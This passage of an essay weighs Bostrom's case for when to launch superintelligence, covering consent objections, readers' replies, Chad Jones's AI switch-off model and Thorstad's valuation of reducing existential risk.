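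Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he suggests getting the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population first. This is the best reply to the surgery comparison. A heart patient chooses the operation, and if it fails, other people live on. Building superintelligence would risk the lives of all eight billion people at once, most of whom had never agreed to it.

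Bostrom told readers who raised similar objections that he would not endorse this way of valuing outcomes as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that studying the parts separately is useful. He also said that governments and voters care much more about present citizens than about people who might live thousands of years from now. One reader answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none. That seems right, and even modest concern for the future changes the result. If people would give up a tenth of their expected life for the sake of later generations, they could wait about 22 years instead of 9 in the table's example, which would halve the launch risk from 32% to 16%.

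Another reader compared two deals. In one, superintelligence has a 97% chance of killing everyone and otherwise lets everyone live for 1,400 years. In the other, it is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the remaining 3% the same long life. The average lifespan is the same in both, so Bostrom's simplest model treats them as equal. The second deal is monstrous, but it leaves survivors who could have children, so the reader concluded that the first must be even worse.

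Bostrom replied that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. This argument is weaker than he suggests when the people who launch the system know the risk. He also replied that the simple model shows only when a launch increases life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. That is fair, but the same comparison can be made with the 32% risk that is acceptable under his more realistic model in the example above.

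The same reader worried that following the model could mean delaying forever. If the best wait is three years, and people rerun the model a year later for everyone then alive, the result might again be three years. This doesn't happen, at least in the simpler delay model, because the level of risk at which launching is best stays the same from year to year while the actual risk falls, so the remaining wait gets shorter. In practice, people might still keep postponing, a danger Bostrom himself discusses.

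Several readers also asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live much longer. Ordinary medical research might slow ageing, and better brain preservation might let people wait for later treatment. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a longer wait, though he thought few people would choose preservation. He models a sudden fall in death rates but does not estimate how likely one is, so it is hard to say how far the 40 years in his calculation understate what people would lose.

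### How background risk changes the value of safety

Economists have compared extinction risk with wealth as well as lifespan. Bostrom mentions a 2024 model by Chad Jones in which AI makes people richer but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction for as long as it runs. Society has to decide when to switch it off. In the simplest version, it should do so when:

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk

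In the United States, a year of life is worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year. Suppose AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Growth divided by risk is then 10, which is more than 6, so society should switch the AI on. As people get richer, they have more to lose, so the value of a year of life rises relative to consumption. Society should switch the AI off when that ratio reaches 10. If each doubling of consumption makes people equally happier, this happens after 40 years, by which time the total risk of extinction is 33%. If extra consumption soon stops making much difference, it happens after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. At a yearly risk of 2%, growth divided by risk would be only 5, and society should never switch the AI on.

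The answer therefore depends more on how much people value luxury than on any fact about AI. It also changes greatly if AI saves lives. In this kind of model, a system that prevents as many deaths each year as it causes on average seems to do no net harm. Bostrom makes the same trade, and both arguments have the same weakness, because a society can recover from a million deaths from disease but not from extinction.

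In the simplest version of Jones's model, the risk of extinction from other causes doesn't change the best time to switch off the AI. A higher risk shortens the future that people stand to lose. If the risk were 5% a year, humanity could expect to last about 20 years, compared with a century at 1%, so extinction by AI would destroy much less. But a shorter future also gives people less time to enjoy being rich, so the benefit of running the AI shrinks by the same proportion as the loss.

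Thorstad examines this effect for work that reduces existential risk in general. Suppose that each century is worth v if humanity survives it, and that the risk is r in every century. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. With a risk of 20% a century, this is 4v, and halving the risk for this century alone raises it to 4.5v. With a risk of 2%, the future is worth 49v, and halving this century's risk raises it to 49.5v. Halving the risk removes a 10% chance of disaster in the first case and only a 1% chance in the second, but the benefit is 0.5v in both, because humanity can expect a much shorter future in the first case.

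As Harris explains, Thorstad concludes that reducing this century's risk is important but not overwhelmingly so, unless humanity is in a "time of perils", a short dangerous period followed by a very safe one, which he doubts. Some people expect the danger to pass as humanity becomes wiser or spreads to other planets, but Thorstad replies that settling space would offer little protection against misaligned AI or bioterrorism. He thinks the best argument for a time of perils is Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic one, that richer societies spend more on safety. But spending may not be enough to control the risks, and new technology could increase the danger faster than wealth reduces it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since examined state risks and transition risks separately in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025).

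Thorstad mentions the possibility that AI could end the time of perils only in a footnote, where he says it raises too many questions for one paper. A reader of Harris's outline objected that this possibility is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Leaving it out is reasonable in a paper about other arguments, but Thorstad's conclusion therefore doesn't settle whether AI could end the time of perils.

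If superintelligence could make humanity safe, launching it safely would be much more important. Suppose a successful launch cut the risk from all causes to 0.1% a century. By Thorstad's formula, the future after the launch would be worth about a thousand centuries, so lowering the launch risk by one percentage point would be worth about ten centuries. If the risk stayed at 20% a century, the same improvement would be worth only 0.04 centuries, or four years. So when a company gives lasting safety as its reason to hurry, that is also a strong reason to spend longer making the launch safe.
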